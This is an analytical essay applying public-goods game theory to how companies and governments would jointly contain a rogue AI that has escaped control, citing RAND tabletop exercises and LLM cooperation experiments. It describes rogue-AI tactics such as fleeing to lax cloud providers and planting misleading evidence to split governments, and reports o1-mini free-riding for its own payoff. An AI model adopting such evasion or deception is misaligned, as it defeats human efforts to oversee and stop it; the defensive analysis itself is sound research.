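In his book *Why Cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett sorts global public goods into five types. Three of them match Hirshleifer's: single best efforts, such as deflecting an asteroid; weakest links, such as securing nuclear materials; and aggregate efforts, such as limiting climate change. He adds mutual restraint, such as countries not using nuclear weapons, and coordination, such as countries all measuring time in the same way.

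AI Impacts (2016), a research group, applied this scheme to the development of safe superintelligent AI. It classed the technical problem of controlling such an AI as a single best effort, and resisting the temptation to seize its benefits for one country as mutual restraint. AI Impacts assumed that governments would lead AI development, but companies lead it today. Its analysis was also about building a safe AI rather than stopping one that had escaped. The next table applies the scheme to the defence tasks described earlier, and its assignments are inferences from how each task works.

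| Task | Closest type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Sum | Each network that someone watches leaves the rogue AI fewer places to hide |
| Attribute | Best shot | One convincing investigation serves everyone who trusts it |
| Warn | Best shot | One clear, early warning can reach everybody |
| Write a patch | Best shot | Everyone can install the best one |
| Install the patch | Weakest link inside a connected network, otherwise a sum | One unpatched machine may let the rogue AI reach the others |
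| Cut off computing power | Weakest link | The rogue AI can move to whichever provider still accepts it |
| Remove copies | Weakest link | A surviving copy can spread again |
| Build a decisive countermeasure | Best shot | Others can use the most effective one at little extra cost |
| Restore services | Sum | Each restored service helps the people who depend on it |

Cutting off computing power comes closest to a weakest-link good if the rogue AI needs very little of it. A copy that survives on one careless provider's servers can rent or steal more computing power elsewhere, so the other providers' work only delays it. Smallpox posed a similar problem, since it could return from any country where it still circulated. But if the AI is dangerous only when it runs many copies at once, nine out of ten equal-sized providers could take away nine-tenths of its strength, and the outcome would come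 closer to depending on the sum of the providers' efforts.

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985), a correction to his earlier article, gives a formula for cases in between. It ranks the efforts and gives the smaller ones more weight. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, for example, efforts of 2, 5 and 9 produce 6.75 units of defence, and one more unit of effort from the weakest defender adds four times as much as one more from the strongest. Cornes (2007), in *Weak Links, Good Shots*, calls goods produced this way "weaker-link" goods. That term probably suits most attempts to cut off a rogue AI's computing power better than "weakest-link".

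Monitoring depends mainly on the sum of the defenders' efforts, because each firm sees only part of what is going on. Ten firms that each watch a different tenth of the world's servers cover all of them, but even an excellent detector at one firm can't see the servers that the other nine watch. The least watched networks matter more than a simple sum implies, because a rogue AI that knows where nobody is looking will go there.

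A decisive countermeasure might be a way to disable the rogue AI by exploiting a flaw in it, or a test that reliably identifies its copies. Only one laboratory needs to develop the countermeasure, but someone still has to run it on every affected network. The defence can therefore change from a best-shot good to a weakest-link good when it is deployed.

Barrett's other two types, mutual restraint and coordination, also apply. Companies may need to refrain from doing business with a rogue AI that offers them money or useful discoveries. They also need to coordinate on a common format for alerts, which should be the easiest of all these problems because no company gains much from using a format that the others can't read.

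### How the remedy changes

Weak defenders need help with weakest-link tasks, and stronger defenders may find it worthwhile to pay for that help. They might give a small cloud provider monitoring software or lend it trained staff. But Blomquist and colleagues warn that some safety measures require advanced AI capabilities, so sharing those measures may also spread capabilities with dangerous security or military uses.

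Some defenders are weak because they are unwilling to improve, not because they lack money. Offering free software won't change a provider that attracts customers by asking them no questions. The other defenders would have to agree on a minimum standard and enforce it, perhaps by refusing to connect to any provider that falls short. According to a table from Barrett's book, reproduced by AI Impacts, enforcement is usually difficult for weakest-link goods but not normally difficult for single best efforts.

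Liability would also have to change. Varian finds that when efforts add up, it is enough to make whichever party can prevent a failure most cheaply liable for everyone else's losses. This doesn't work for a weakest-link good, because the defence needs an effort from everyone and a party that expects full compensation has no reason to make one. He recommends a negligence rule, under which a court sets a standard of care and only those who fall short of it pay. Each party then does best to meet the standard, provided it expects the others to do the same.

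For a best-shot good, it makes sense to back the defender most likely to succeed, or a few of them if nobody knows which approach will work. Splitting resources evenly among all defenders could leave every project too small. But the others would have to trust whoever they backed, because a tool that can disable a rogue AI might also disable a competitor's AI. The strongest defender may also build something that mainly serves its own needs. In a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), Barrett notes that researchers developed effective vaccines against global diseases but not against those that threaten only the poorest countries.

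Barrett also argues there that differences between countries make public goods easier to supply. This is true when one country has enough at stake to fund the good alone, as with many goods that depend on total effort or on the single best effort. Differences make a weakest-link good harder to supply unless the countries that care most pay those that care least.

Defenders need a way to share the cost of monitoring, as NATO's members did with their depots and pipelines. The order in which defenders commit also matters. If their efforts add up, the defender with the most at stake can announce first that it will contribute nothing and leave the work to others. In the four-defender example, this would cut the total effort from 10 units to 4. Varian therefore suggests that the party with less to gain should commit first. For a weakest-link good, it helps if defenders commit publicly one after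 another, whoever starts.

### Two firms that can infect each other

So far, defenders could choose any amount of effort. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, study a simpler choice, whether to buy protection when part of the danger comes through somebody else. Their main example is airlines that screen baggage. In December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland. By their account, the bag containing the bomb started in Malta and changed planes at Frankfurt and London, and nobody inspected it at either airport. Pan Am could therefore have lost the aircraft even if it had screened every bag its own passengers checked in.

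Suppose two firms face the same risk from a rogue AI. An unprotected firm has a probability *p* of suffering a direct attack. The AI also has a probability *q* of entering an unprotected firm and going on to damage its neighbour. A successful attack costs the victim *L*, and protection costs *c*. Protection stops direct attacks and prevents the firm from passing on an attack, but it doesn't stop an attack that arrives through the neighbour. Each firm can lose *L* only once.

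If the neighbour has protection, a firm either pays *c* to protect itself or faces an expected loss of *pL*. It buys protection if *c* is less than *pL*.

If the neighbour has none, protection leaves the firm with a total expected cost of *c* + *qL*. Without protection, its expected loss is

*pL* + (1 − *p*)*qL*.

The factor (1 − *p*) is there because an attack through the neighbour does further harm only if a direct attack hasn't already ruined the firm. The firm now buys protection only if *c* is less than *p*(1 − *q*)*L*, a stricter condition than before. Protection is worth less to the firm because it may well suffer the same loss through its neighbour anyway.

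A firm therefore protects itself whatever its neighbour does if *c* is below *p*(1 − *q*)*L*, and never does so if *c* is above *pL*. If *c* is between the two, the firm copies its neighbour. With the invented values *p* = 0.2, *q* = 0.5, *L* = 100 and *c* = 15, the thresholds are 10 and 20, so the firm copies its neighbour. The table shows one firm's expected cost.

| | Neighbour protects itself | Neighbour doesn't |
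|---|---|---|
| Firm protects itself | 15 | 65 |
| Firm doesn't | 20 | 60 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for both firms to buy protection, and also for neither to buy it. Each firm's expected cost is 15 if both buy protection and 60 if neither does. Two sensibly managed firms could stay in the worse equilibrium for years, because a firm that bought protection alone would raise its expected cost from 60 to 65.

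Here a firm wants to protect itself once it is confident that the other will, whereas in the dark lane each household did better without a lamp whatever its neighbours did. If protection cost 30 instead of 15, the firms would have the same problem as the households. Both would be better off if both had protection, at a cost of 30 each rather than 60, but each would do better still by leaving it to the other. Reassurance can be enough when protection costs 15, but at 30 someone would have to enforce an agreement or subsidise protection.

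In this example, a firm is more likely to be damaged through its neighbour than by a direct attack. That is possible if a rogue AI can pass quietly through one firm to reach another, as the bomb passed through other airlines. For computer viruses, Kunreuther and Heal assume that *q* is no greater than *p*, because a machine has to catch a virus before it can pass it on. If *q* is 0.1, two firms copy each other only when protection costs between 18 and 20.

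In a computer network, however, one infected computer can infect all the others, so the lower threshold falls as the network grows. This threshold, the most a firm would pay for protection when no other firm has it, is *p*(1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹*L* for *n* firms, or 7.7 for ten firms and about 0.1 for fifty. The airlines' incentive never falls that far because a bomb can destroy only one aircraft, but a rogue AI that copies itself is more like a computer virus.

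### Tipping

In the example where protection costs 15, a subsidy of just over 5 would persuade one firm to buy it even if the firm expected its neighbour to do nothing. The neighbour would then buy protection without a subsidy, and their combined expected cost would fall from 120 to 30. Economists call this tipping, where a change by one party or a small group gives all the others a reason to change too.

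Heal and Kunreuther (2004) give an example in *Interdependent Security* with three airlines, where a bomb costs its victim 1,000. Without screening, the third airline has a 0.3 chance of passing a bomb to each of the others, compared with 0.1 for each of the first two. Screening costs the first two airlines 85 each and the third 200.

While nobody screens, the first two airlines would each pay at most 63 for screening, so they don't buy it. If the third starts screening, the amount they would pay rises to 90, and both buy it. The expected cost for each of the first two then falls from 433 to 85, and the third's falls from 352 to 200. But the third won't start on its own, because screening costs it 200 and is worth only 162 to it while the others do nothing. The first two could pay the difference of 38 and still save a great deal.

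Tipping can also happen in stages. If the second airline's screening cost 95, only the first airline would follow the third at the start. The second would then face no danger from either of them, so screening would be worth 100 to it and it would screen too.

The party to persuade first is the one whose lack of protection does most harm to the others, which may be neither the largest defender nor the least protected one. Against a rogue AI, a good candidate might be a software supplier whose updates reach thousands of companies. Under some simplifying assumptions, Heal and Kunreuther prove that the cheapest group to subsidise is also the smallest group that can tip the rest into protecting themselves. *The interdependent security problem in the defense industrial base* simulates the model on a network based on defence contracts, and finds that the network's shape may affect policies meant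 to cause tipping.

Tipping is easier when the attacker looks for the easiest target, because each firm that buys protection gives the rest a stronger reason to follow. A rogue AI in need of servers would probably choose its targets this way.

But tipping works only when each firm's protection becomes more valuable as others protect themselves. If a firm's protection also blocks attacks that come through its neighbours, it becomes less valuable as they grow safer, just as a vaccine is less useful to someone whose neighbours have all had it. Heal and Kunreuther find that research can't tip either, because one firm's discoveries give the others less reason to look for their own. Subsidising the first firm to install a patch could therefore lead others to install it in turn, but if the subsidy goes to the first laboratory to seek a countermeasure, its rivals may stop looking.

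### What the model leaves out

The tipping result depends on the assumption that a firm can lose *L* only once. If each successful attack did separate damage, a firm in the two-firm example with an unprotected neighbour would expect to lose 70 without protection, compared with a total cost of 65 with it. It would buy protection whatever its neighbour did, so one firm's decision could not tip the other's. The model therefore suits attacks that could ruin a firm or take over its whole network, but is a poor fit for a long series of small thefts.

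The firms in the model also make a single decision and know the odds. *You Can Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2002) acknowledges that real protection costs money at the start and brings benefits over many years. Many people won't buy it because they are short-sighted or can't afford the initial cost, and a long-term loan might help them. Others spend more than the expected loss would justify, for peace of mind. With a rogue AI, nobody has good estimates of *p* or *q*. Two managers who face the same danger could easily reach different decisions, and neither could be sure what the other would do.

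*L* also leaves out harm to the public. If protection costs 25 and is worth at most 20 to each firm, neither firm would buy it even if the other had it, so tipping can't help, however much the public would gain.

The main version of Varian's model treats the attacker as a fixed risk. Varian also considers an attacker who chooses how hard to try, so that the outcome depends on the defender's effort minus the attacker's. If effort is less of a burden for the defender than for the attacker, relative to what each stands to gain, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it away. If effort is less of a burden for the attacker, the defender has to work as hard as it can, and the attacker keeps trying. A rogue AI that runs on stolen servers and faces deletion if it loses would have low costs and a great deal to gain, so protection that would deter an ordinary criminal might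 not deter it.

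## Waiting for someone else to act

Best-shot tasks, such as sending a warning or writing a patch, need only one volunteer. Several defenders may each be willing to do the job if nobody else will, but each would rather leave it to another, so they may all wait for hours or never act.

### When one volunteer is enough

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann modeled this situation as a simple game in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). In the game, *n* defenders each decide whether to act without seeing what the others do. If at least one acts, every defender gains *b*; otherwise, nobody gains anything. Each defender that acts also loses *c*, which is less than *b*.

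A defender here, unlike a household in the dark lane, should act if it expects nobody else to, and hold back if it expects that somebody will. The game therefore has *n* Nash equilibria in which exactly one defender acts, and each defender prefers those in which another does. Naming a responder beforehand would settle who acts. Otherwise identical defenders have no way to tell which of them should, so theorists usually study the one equilibrium in which they all act with the same probability.

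Let *q* be the chance that a given defender holds back. A defender that acts gets *b* − *c* for certain. One that holds back gets *b* unless the other *n* − 1 all hold back too, so it can expect *b*(1 − *q*ⁿ⁻¹). The two must be equal in equilibrium, because otherwise every defender would choose the better one. That makes *q*ⁿ⁻¹ equal to *c*/*b*, and the chance that all *n* hold back is

*q*ⁿ = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n* − 1)).

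The table gives the results when acting costs a tenth of what it is worth to each defender (an invented figure).

| Defenders | Chance that a given defender acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 6% |
| 10 | 23% | 8% |
| 100 | 2% | 10% |

Each extra defender makes the others so much more reluctant that the group as a whole becomes less likely to act, though the chance that nobody acts never rises above *c*/*b*. With ten defenders, there is also a 70 per cent chance that two or more will do a job that needed only one. Each defender's average payoff is *b* − *c*, the same as if it had simply volunteered.

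*Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* (2009) concludes that somebody is more likely to volunteer when failure would do more damage. If acting costs a thousandth of what it is worth, ten defenders all hold back only about once in 2,000 times. This is fairly reassuring about a rogue AI that everyone recognises as a catastrophe, but the first signs may look like an ordinary break-in. A firm that sees a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster in some odd network traffic will value a response at about a thousandth of what it would pay to stop a certain disaster.

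In laboratory versions of the game, people also volunteer more often than the equilibrium predicts, although they do so less often in larger groups. *Let George Do It* adds that it is easy to find large groups that have overcome the problem.

### How long defenders would wait

Defenders in a real incident would notice after an hour that nobody had acted, and could still step in. *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) explains that when people can observe one another, they have to decide how long to wait before volunteering. Game theorists call this a war of attrition, because waiting harms everyone until somebody gives in. *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* (Bliss and Nalebuff, 1984) studies the private supply of a public good in this way. A simpler version with identical defenders is enough to show how their number affects the delay.

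Suppose every defender loses *w* for each hour that the rogue AI runs free, and whoever stops it pays *c*. In any short interval *t*, each defender acts with probability λ*t*. A defender that waits through the interval loses *wt*. There is also a probability (*n* − 1)λ*t* that one of the others acts and saves it the cost *c*. In equilibrium the loss and the expected saving are equal, so

*w* = (*n* − 1)λ*c*.

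The group as a whole acts at the rate *n*λ, which makes the expected delay 1/(*n*λ), or

(*n* − 1)*c*/(*nw*).

Suppose a defender loses *c* = 10 by acting, and every defender loses *w* = 1 for each hour that nobody acts. Two defenders take an average of 5 hours before one of them acts, and twenty take 9.5. If one of the twenty acted at once, the group would lose 10 in total. When they wait for each other instead, they lose an average of 10 each, or 200 in total.

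If the rogue AI's copies double every two hours, their number grows about 6-fold in 5 hours and about 27-fold in 9.5. The chance of a long wait makes the comparison worse for the larger group, because twenty defenders have a 12 per cent chance of waiting more than 20 hours, compared with 2 per cent for two defenders. In 20 hours the copies double ten times, which multiplies their number by about a thousand.

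These figures hold *c* and *w* fixed, but a rogue AI with more copies would do more harm every hour and be harder to remove. Suppose *c* and *w* both grow at the same rate *g* as the number of copies. A defender that waits then also faces a larger *c* if it has to act later, so the condition becomes *w* + *gc* = (*n* − 1)λ*c*, with *w* and *c* at their starting values. When the copies double every two hours, *g* is about 0.35 an hour, and the expected delay falls to 1.1 hours for two defenders and 2.1 for twenty.

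Defenders who know that the problem is doubling would therefore wait much less. In the first hours, though, each may know only about the copies on its own machines. And if the burden of removing the AI grows to exceed the benefit to any single defender, none of them will act alone.

Real defenders also differ. The one that can act most easily, or loses most from delay, has the strongest reason to go first, and a larger group is more likely to include a defender that can act with almost no difficulty. Twenty varied defenders might therefore respond sooner than two, contrary to the simple model.

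### What bystanders do

Psychologists have studied a similar kind of waiting in emergencies where one person's help might be enough. Their interest grew after the murder of Kitty Genovese in 1964, when the press reported that 38 people had watched and done nothing. Later research has questioned that account.

*Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968) describes an experiment in which each participant overheard what seemed to be someone having an epileptic seizure. Some participants believed they were the only listener, while others believed that one or four unseen people could hear it too. *Bystander Apathy* reports that 85 per cent of those who thought they were the only listener responded, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought they were in a group of six, including the victim. Those in the supposed group of six took 166 seconds on average to respond, compared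 with 52 seconds for those who thought they were the only listener, according to Oddly Psychology's *Bystander Effect*.

The victim needs only one person to help. If five listeners each respond 31 per cent of the time, independently of one another, the chance that at least one responds is 84 per cent, almost the same as with a single listener.

Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2019), in *Would I be Helped?*, examined 219 surveillance-camera recordings of real public quarrels and fights in Amsterdam, Cape Town and the English city of Lancaster. In 90.9 per cent of them, at least one bystander stepped in to calm things down or help a victim, and the rate didn't differ significantly between the three countries. Each additional bystander multiplied the odds that somebody would help by about 1.1.

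This is better evidence about how people behave on the street than a staged seizure can provide, and other research supports it. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites an older meta-analysis in which the usual bystander effect disappeared in violent or dangerous emergencies, where the presence of others could even make people more likely to help. Still, an average of about 16 bystanders were present at each of Philpot and colleagues' incidents, and fewer than 4 intervened. Most people left it to others, and the victims usually got help because so many people were there.

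Stepping into a quarrel may also be easier and safer than it looks. The count included calming gestures, and *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, a review of camera studies, reports that helpers run a low risk of becoming victims. A cloud company that shuts down thousands of servers gives up much more. Bystanders on a street can also see the fight and one another, whereas a company may not know whether its competitors have found the same intruder or are responding to it. In that respect, it is more like the listeners in the 1968 experiment. The same review concludes that people are usually willing to intervene in serious emergencies and stresses how well they coordinate. If a company could see how others were responding, it would at least know what was left to do.

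### When the group must reach a target

Cutting off a rogue AI's computing power would usually take many defenders, and each might hope the others will do enough without its help. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues tested a similar problem with real money in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). Players in groups of six started with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player put €0, €2 or €4 into a shared fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90, 50 or 10 per cent chance of losing all their remaining money, depending on the group.

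At 90 per cent risk, a player who gave €2 every round would go home with €20 if the others did the same. If nobody gave anything, each could expect only €4. Even so, five of the ten groups missed the target, the news agency IPS reported. Players contributed at first, but some stopped, hoping others would make up the difference. No group succeeded at 10 per cent risk, but that was reasonable, because players who gave nothing could expect to keep €36.

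These players knew the target, but defenders might not know how much computing power they had to take from a rogue AI before it stopped being dangerous. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would collapse once uncertainty about the target passed a certain point. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes how Barrett and Dannenberg tested this. Groups of ten bought chips costing €0.10 or €1 each, with a limit of ten of each kind per player. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, but if the group bought too few, each player lost €15. Players could make nonbinding proposals and pledges before buying.

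| What players knew about the number of chips needed | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 80% |
| Between 145 and 155 | 40% |
| Between 140 and 160 | 0% |
| Between 135 and 165 | 0% |
| Between 100 and 200 | 0% |

The payoffs explain why success fell so sharply. When the target lies between 140 and 160, an extra chip within that range lowers the chance of losing €15 by about 5 percentage points. Including the €0.05 it pays back, the chip is worth about €0.80 to the buyer, so a selfish player won't spend €1 on it. If the range is 145 to 155, the same chip lowers the chance by about 10 percentage points and is worth about €1.55. When everyone knows that the target is exactly 150 and the group has bought just enough chips, each player is pivotal, meaning that their choice alone decides whether the group succeeds, and a player who drops out loses €15.

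Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether a late warning could help groups that started out uncertain about how much they needed to give. Their 240 participants played a version of Milinski's game in which a group that fell short lost 90 per cent of its remaining money. Some groups knew that the target was $120, and the rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range. Measured against a target of $120, 90 per cent of the groups that knew the target gave enough, compared with 30 per cent of those that stayed uncertain. The figure was 40 per cent for groups whose range narrowed to $84–156, and 70 per cent for those whose range narrowed to $108–132.

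With only ten groups in each condition, the difference between 30 and 70 per cent wasn't statistically significant, but the groups that received the more precise warning did contribute significantly more in the second half. Even so, only a fifth of these groups gave the $132, or $22 per player, that would have guaranteed their safety.

A good estimate of how many machines a rogue AI needs could therefore be almost as valuable to defenders as taking machines away from it. A vague estimate might do little good. A company that can supply 2 per cent of the necessary effort has a much stronger reason to do so when it knows the others have supplied 98 per cent than when the target could be half or double what they have supplied.

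### Would AI systems wait less?

AI systems could notice an intrusion and respond in seconds, which would remove much of the delay caused by meetings and sleep. They wouldn't necessarily remove the delay in the war of attrition, which depends on *c* and *w*. However fast a defender thinks, it still gains if another one acts instead. A defender's AI would wait less only if it were more willing than its owner to make a sacrifice for the group.

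Researchers have tested this readiness in large language models. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues had seven copies of the same model play a public-goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, every copy received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and shared equally. In a group of seven, a player got back only 0.23 tokens for each one it contributed. Players could also choose to join a group whose members could reward or punish one another.

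Llama-3.3-70B gave 18.7 tokens on average, about as many as people gave in an earlier experiment of the same design. The other three conventional models gave about 14, and none of the four ever gave 5 or fewer, which Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues counted as free-riding. The o1 models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, free-rode often. o1-mini did so 69 per cent of the time, giving 5.4 tokens on average, and o1-preview did so 51 per cent of the time. Explaining one of its choices, o1-mini wrote that giving nothing would maximise its own payoff.

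The evidence is weak for the title's suggestion that reasoning itself was to blame. Another reasoning model, o3-mini, gave more on average when it reasoned for longer, contributing 9.3 tokens at the low setting, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. At the medium setting it never free-rode. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at its high setting also each come from a single run.

Later work has found large differences between models. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025), models facing a social dilemma split into egoistic and altruistic types, and changing the prompt didn't change a model's type. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared eleven models with people in a public-goods game. Eight gave about as much as people do in the first round. People usually give less as such a game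 goes on, but only one model did, and seven gave more at the end than at the start. When the models could pay to punish one another, contributions fell the most among those that spent the most on punishment. Defenders shouldn't assume that penalties that keep people cooperating will work on AI agents.

Milinski's game is the closest test of this question. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) ran it with five commercial models at eleven levels of risk, from zero to certain loss. An equal share of the target was 20 of each player's 40 units.

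| Model | Average given at zero risk | Games that reached the target, all risk levels | Average given at 90% risk when told that only its own payoff matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 98% | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 70% | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 2% | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 100% | 38.7 |

Three of the models did much better than Milinski's human groups when the risk was high. But four of the five contributed a full or nearly full share even when there was nothing to lose, so they seem to contribute by default rather than in response to the danger. When asked separately, several correctly identified which strategy would earn more at a given risk, but then contributed the same amount regardless of the risk. A defender would therefore learn little about how its AI would act in an incident by asking it.

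A model's contribution habits can fail when it plays with other models. Qwen3-235B usually gave its share for nine rounds and nothing in the tenth, which left its groups just short. When one copy of it joined five copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which always succeeded in groups of its own copies, the target was out of reach in 19 of 30 games. Grok 4.20 gave so much more than its share that it could often make up for such a partner. Most of the other models gave less as more copies of Grok joined the group, and GPT-5.6 Luna cut its contribution to about half a fair share when it played with five of them.

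The owners' choice of model also matters. When Huynh and colleagues simulated six agents that tended to copy whichever strategy earned most, the population drifted towards Qwen3-235B, because the player that gives least in a group always keeps most. At 90 per cent risk, groups then reached the target in 47 per cent of games, compared with 76 per cent with models picked at random. In a population of 30, the same process favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. A few large AI companies that compare their costs mainly with one another may be closer to the six-agent case.

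These results are not strong evidence about how deployed systems would behave. Huynh and colleagues tested one game, in English, and ran it ten times per condition. They chose models that companies might run in large numbers rather than their makers' most capable ones. The game also has no time element, so it measures how much a model gives, not how long it waits for others to move first. In deployment, a company also decides what its AI may do without permission. An agent that needs a manager's approval to suspend a customer's account will wait for that approval, even if the same model gave a lot in the game.

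## Disagreement over who should respond, and how a rogue AI could exploit it

In the models so far, defenders agree on what needs to be done and hold back only because they would rather someone else did it. In a real incident, they may also disagree about what needs to be done. One government may see an act of war where another sees a software failure. A company that would gladly lend its engineers may refuse to help if the plan is to switch off its own servers.

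Suppose three cloud companies each own a data centre, and closing any one of the three would stop a rogue AI. If nobody closes one, each company loses 20. If one company closes its data centre, it loses 30 and the other two lose nothing. The total loss is therefore 60 if they do nothing and 30 if one closes. But no company will volunteer, since it would lose 30 instead of 20, and each will vote to close somebody else's data centre. A proposal to close a particular company's data centre would pass by two votes to one under majority rule, but would fail if the owner had to consent.

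The other two companies could pay the owner 6 each, which would cut its loss to 18 and still leave them 14 better off. But the companies would first have to agree that the shutdown was necessary, and on whose data centre to close and how much to pay, possibly within hours.

### A crisis played out four times

RAND, an American research organisation, has asked officials and analysts to act out a crisis of this kind. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of a scenario called "Robot Insurgency", held over two months from spring 2025 with about 50 participants in all. In each run, 11 to 14 people played members of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor.

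In the first turn, an unknown attacker has attacked self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power supplies across the United States. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries report similar attacks. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

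The players' preferred response depended heavily on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players favoured | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Welcome member |
| A rogue AI | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Necessary partner |

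The players saw responding to China and responding to a rogue AI as mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly rush forces towards the Taiwan Strait while asking China for close cooperation against a rogue AI operating in both countries' networks.

They also identified three "no-regret" actions, which would be right whoever was responsible: strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. A government can begin most of this at home without agreement from other countries, which is a large advantage in the first hours. However, these actions would leave copies of a rogue AI running in other countries, and isolating a data centre may well not be a "no-regret" action for its owner.

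The players kept arguing even after they knew the culprit. In every run they wanted to shut down infected or vulnerable machines, but they doubted that the government could do so selectively. They didn't know which machines were most at risk or what a shutdown would do to the economy. They would also need help from the companies that build and run the machines, some of which were foreign. In two runs they discussed fitting products with shutdown switches, which raised worries about security and civil rights. Two groups also debated what to ask of the public, without settling the question. Some players wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed.

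In every run, the players thought cooperation with other countries, including China, would be vital against the AI, and they wanted a private channel to Beijing set up beforehand. (According to Axios, the United States announced an AI-incident channel with China in September 2026.) But the players also wanted ways to deter China and others from taking advantage of the crisis. Each side would therefore have to share information about its weakened networks with a rival it was also trying to deter.

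This evidence is limited because every player had the role of an American official, so nobody spoke for China or for a cloud company that could lose servers. About two-thirds of the participants were analysts rather than current or former officials. RAND's staff drew the findings from notes of the discussions, made small changes to the scenario between runs and ran no statistical tests. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later exercise in the same series, about an AI-generated virus, which had ten runs and 119 participants. Still, the conflict between the responses to China and to a rogue AI doesn't depend much on who was playing, because it follows from what the responses involve.

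### Acting without knowing who did it

Players in all four runs wanted the government to invest in attribution, and a calculation shows why attribution matters so much. Suppose a government suspects either a rival state or a rogue AI, and values the results of its choices as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | The rival state did it | A rogue AI did it |
|---|---|---|
| Mobilise against the rival | 10 | −40 |
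| Cooperate with the rival | −20 | 10 |
| Take only no-regret measures | 2 | 2 |

Let *p* be the probability that a rogue AI is responsible. Mobilising is worth 10 − 50*p* on average, and cooperating is worth 30*p* − 20. The government should therefore mobilise if *p* is below 16 per cent and cooperate if it is above 73 per cent. Between those values, it should stick to no-regret measures.

Two allies that put *p* at 70 and 75 per cent almost agree about the facts, yet one would stay behind its own defences while the other called for a joint operation. A rogue AI could exploit this range just by planting enough misleading evidence to keep each government unsure, without convincing anyone of a false story. If it could also push a government's estimate below 16 per cent, two of the most powerful defenders might turn on each other.

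Better evidence would narrow the disagreement, but it is spread across many organizations. Smith and colleagues note that the US government has limited ability to monitor what an AI does on private networks and would depend on the networks' owners for information. Much of the expertise is also outside government, at AI companies, and the company that built the suspected system may have a reason to blame something else.

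Who investigates also matters. If American intelligence found that a rogue AI was responsible, the finding might satisfy Washington and its allies but not Beijing, which could suspect a cover story for an American attack. An investigation that both sides could check would be more useful than a slightly better one that only one side trusted. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that AI developers, government departments and national AI institutes coordinate better across sectors and borders.

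### When one defender does too much

A defender that feels sure of the facts may do the opposite of free-riding and take a drastic step that the others think is a mistake. In Smith and colleagues' exercises, players said fear of further attacks would make them favour more aggressive responses. Their ideas for attacking the rogue AI ranged from isolating one data centre to using weapons that destroy electronics over a wide area.

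Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that if any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, somebody will take a harmful step too often, even if all the members care only about the common good. They call this the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought one or two dozen wild rabbits to Australia in 1859 so he could hunt them. Many others could have done so but hadn't. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

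In their model, a step has a true value *V* to the group, and each of *n* members sees *V* plus a random error. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors, one member mistakes a harmful step for a useful one with probability 1 − *F*(−*V*). The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − *F*(−*V*)ⁿ.

The same arithmetic applies in reverse when a useful step needs everyone's consent, because any member can block it by mistakenly judging it harmful. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. The table uses normally distributed errors in members' judgments, with a standard deviation of 1, and a true value of −1 for a harmful step and +1 for a useful one.

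| Members | Someone takes a harmful step that needs only one | Someone blocks a useful step that needs all | A majority vote gets either one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 3 | 40% | 40% | 7% |
| 5 | 58% | 58% | 3% |
| 9 | 79% | 79% | under 1% |

Defence against a rogue AI would involve some steps that require defenders to agree and others that one defender could take alone. Five well-meaning governments could fail to agree on a joint shutdown that would have worked, and one of them could then launch a much worse response on its own.

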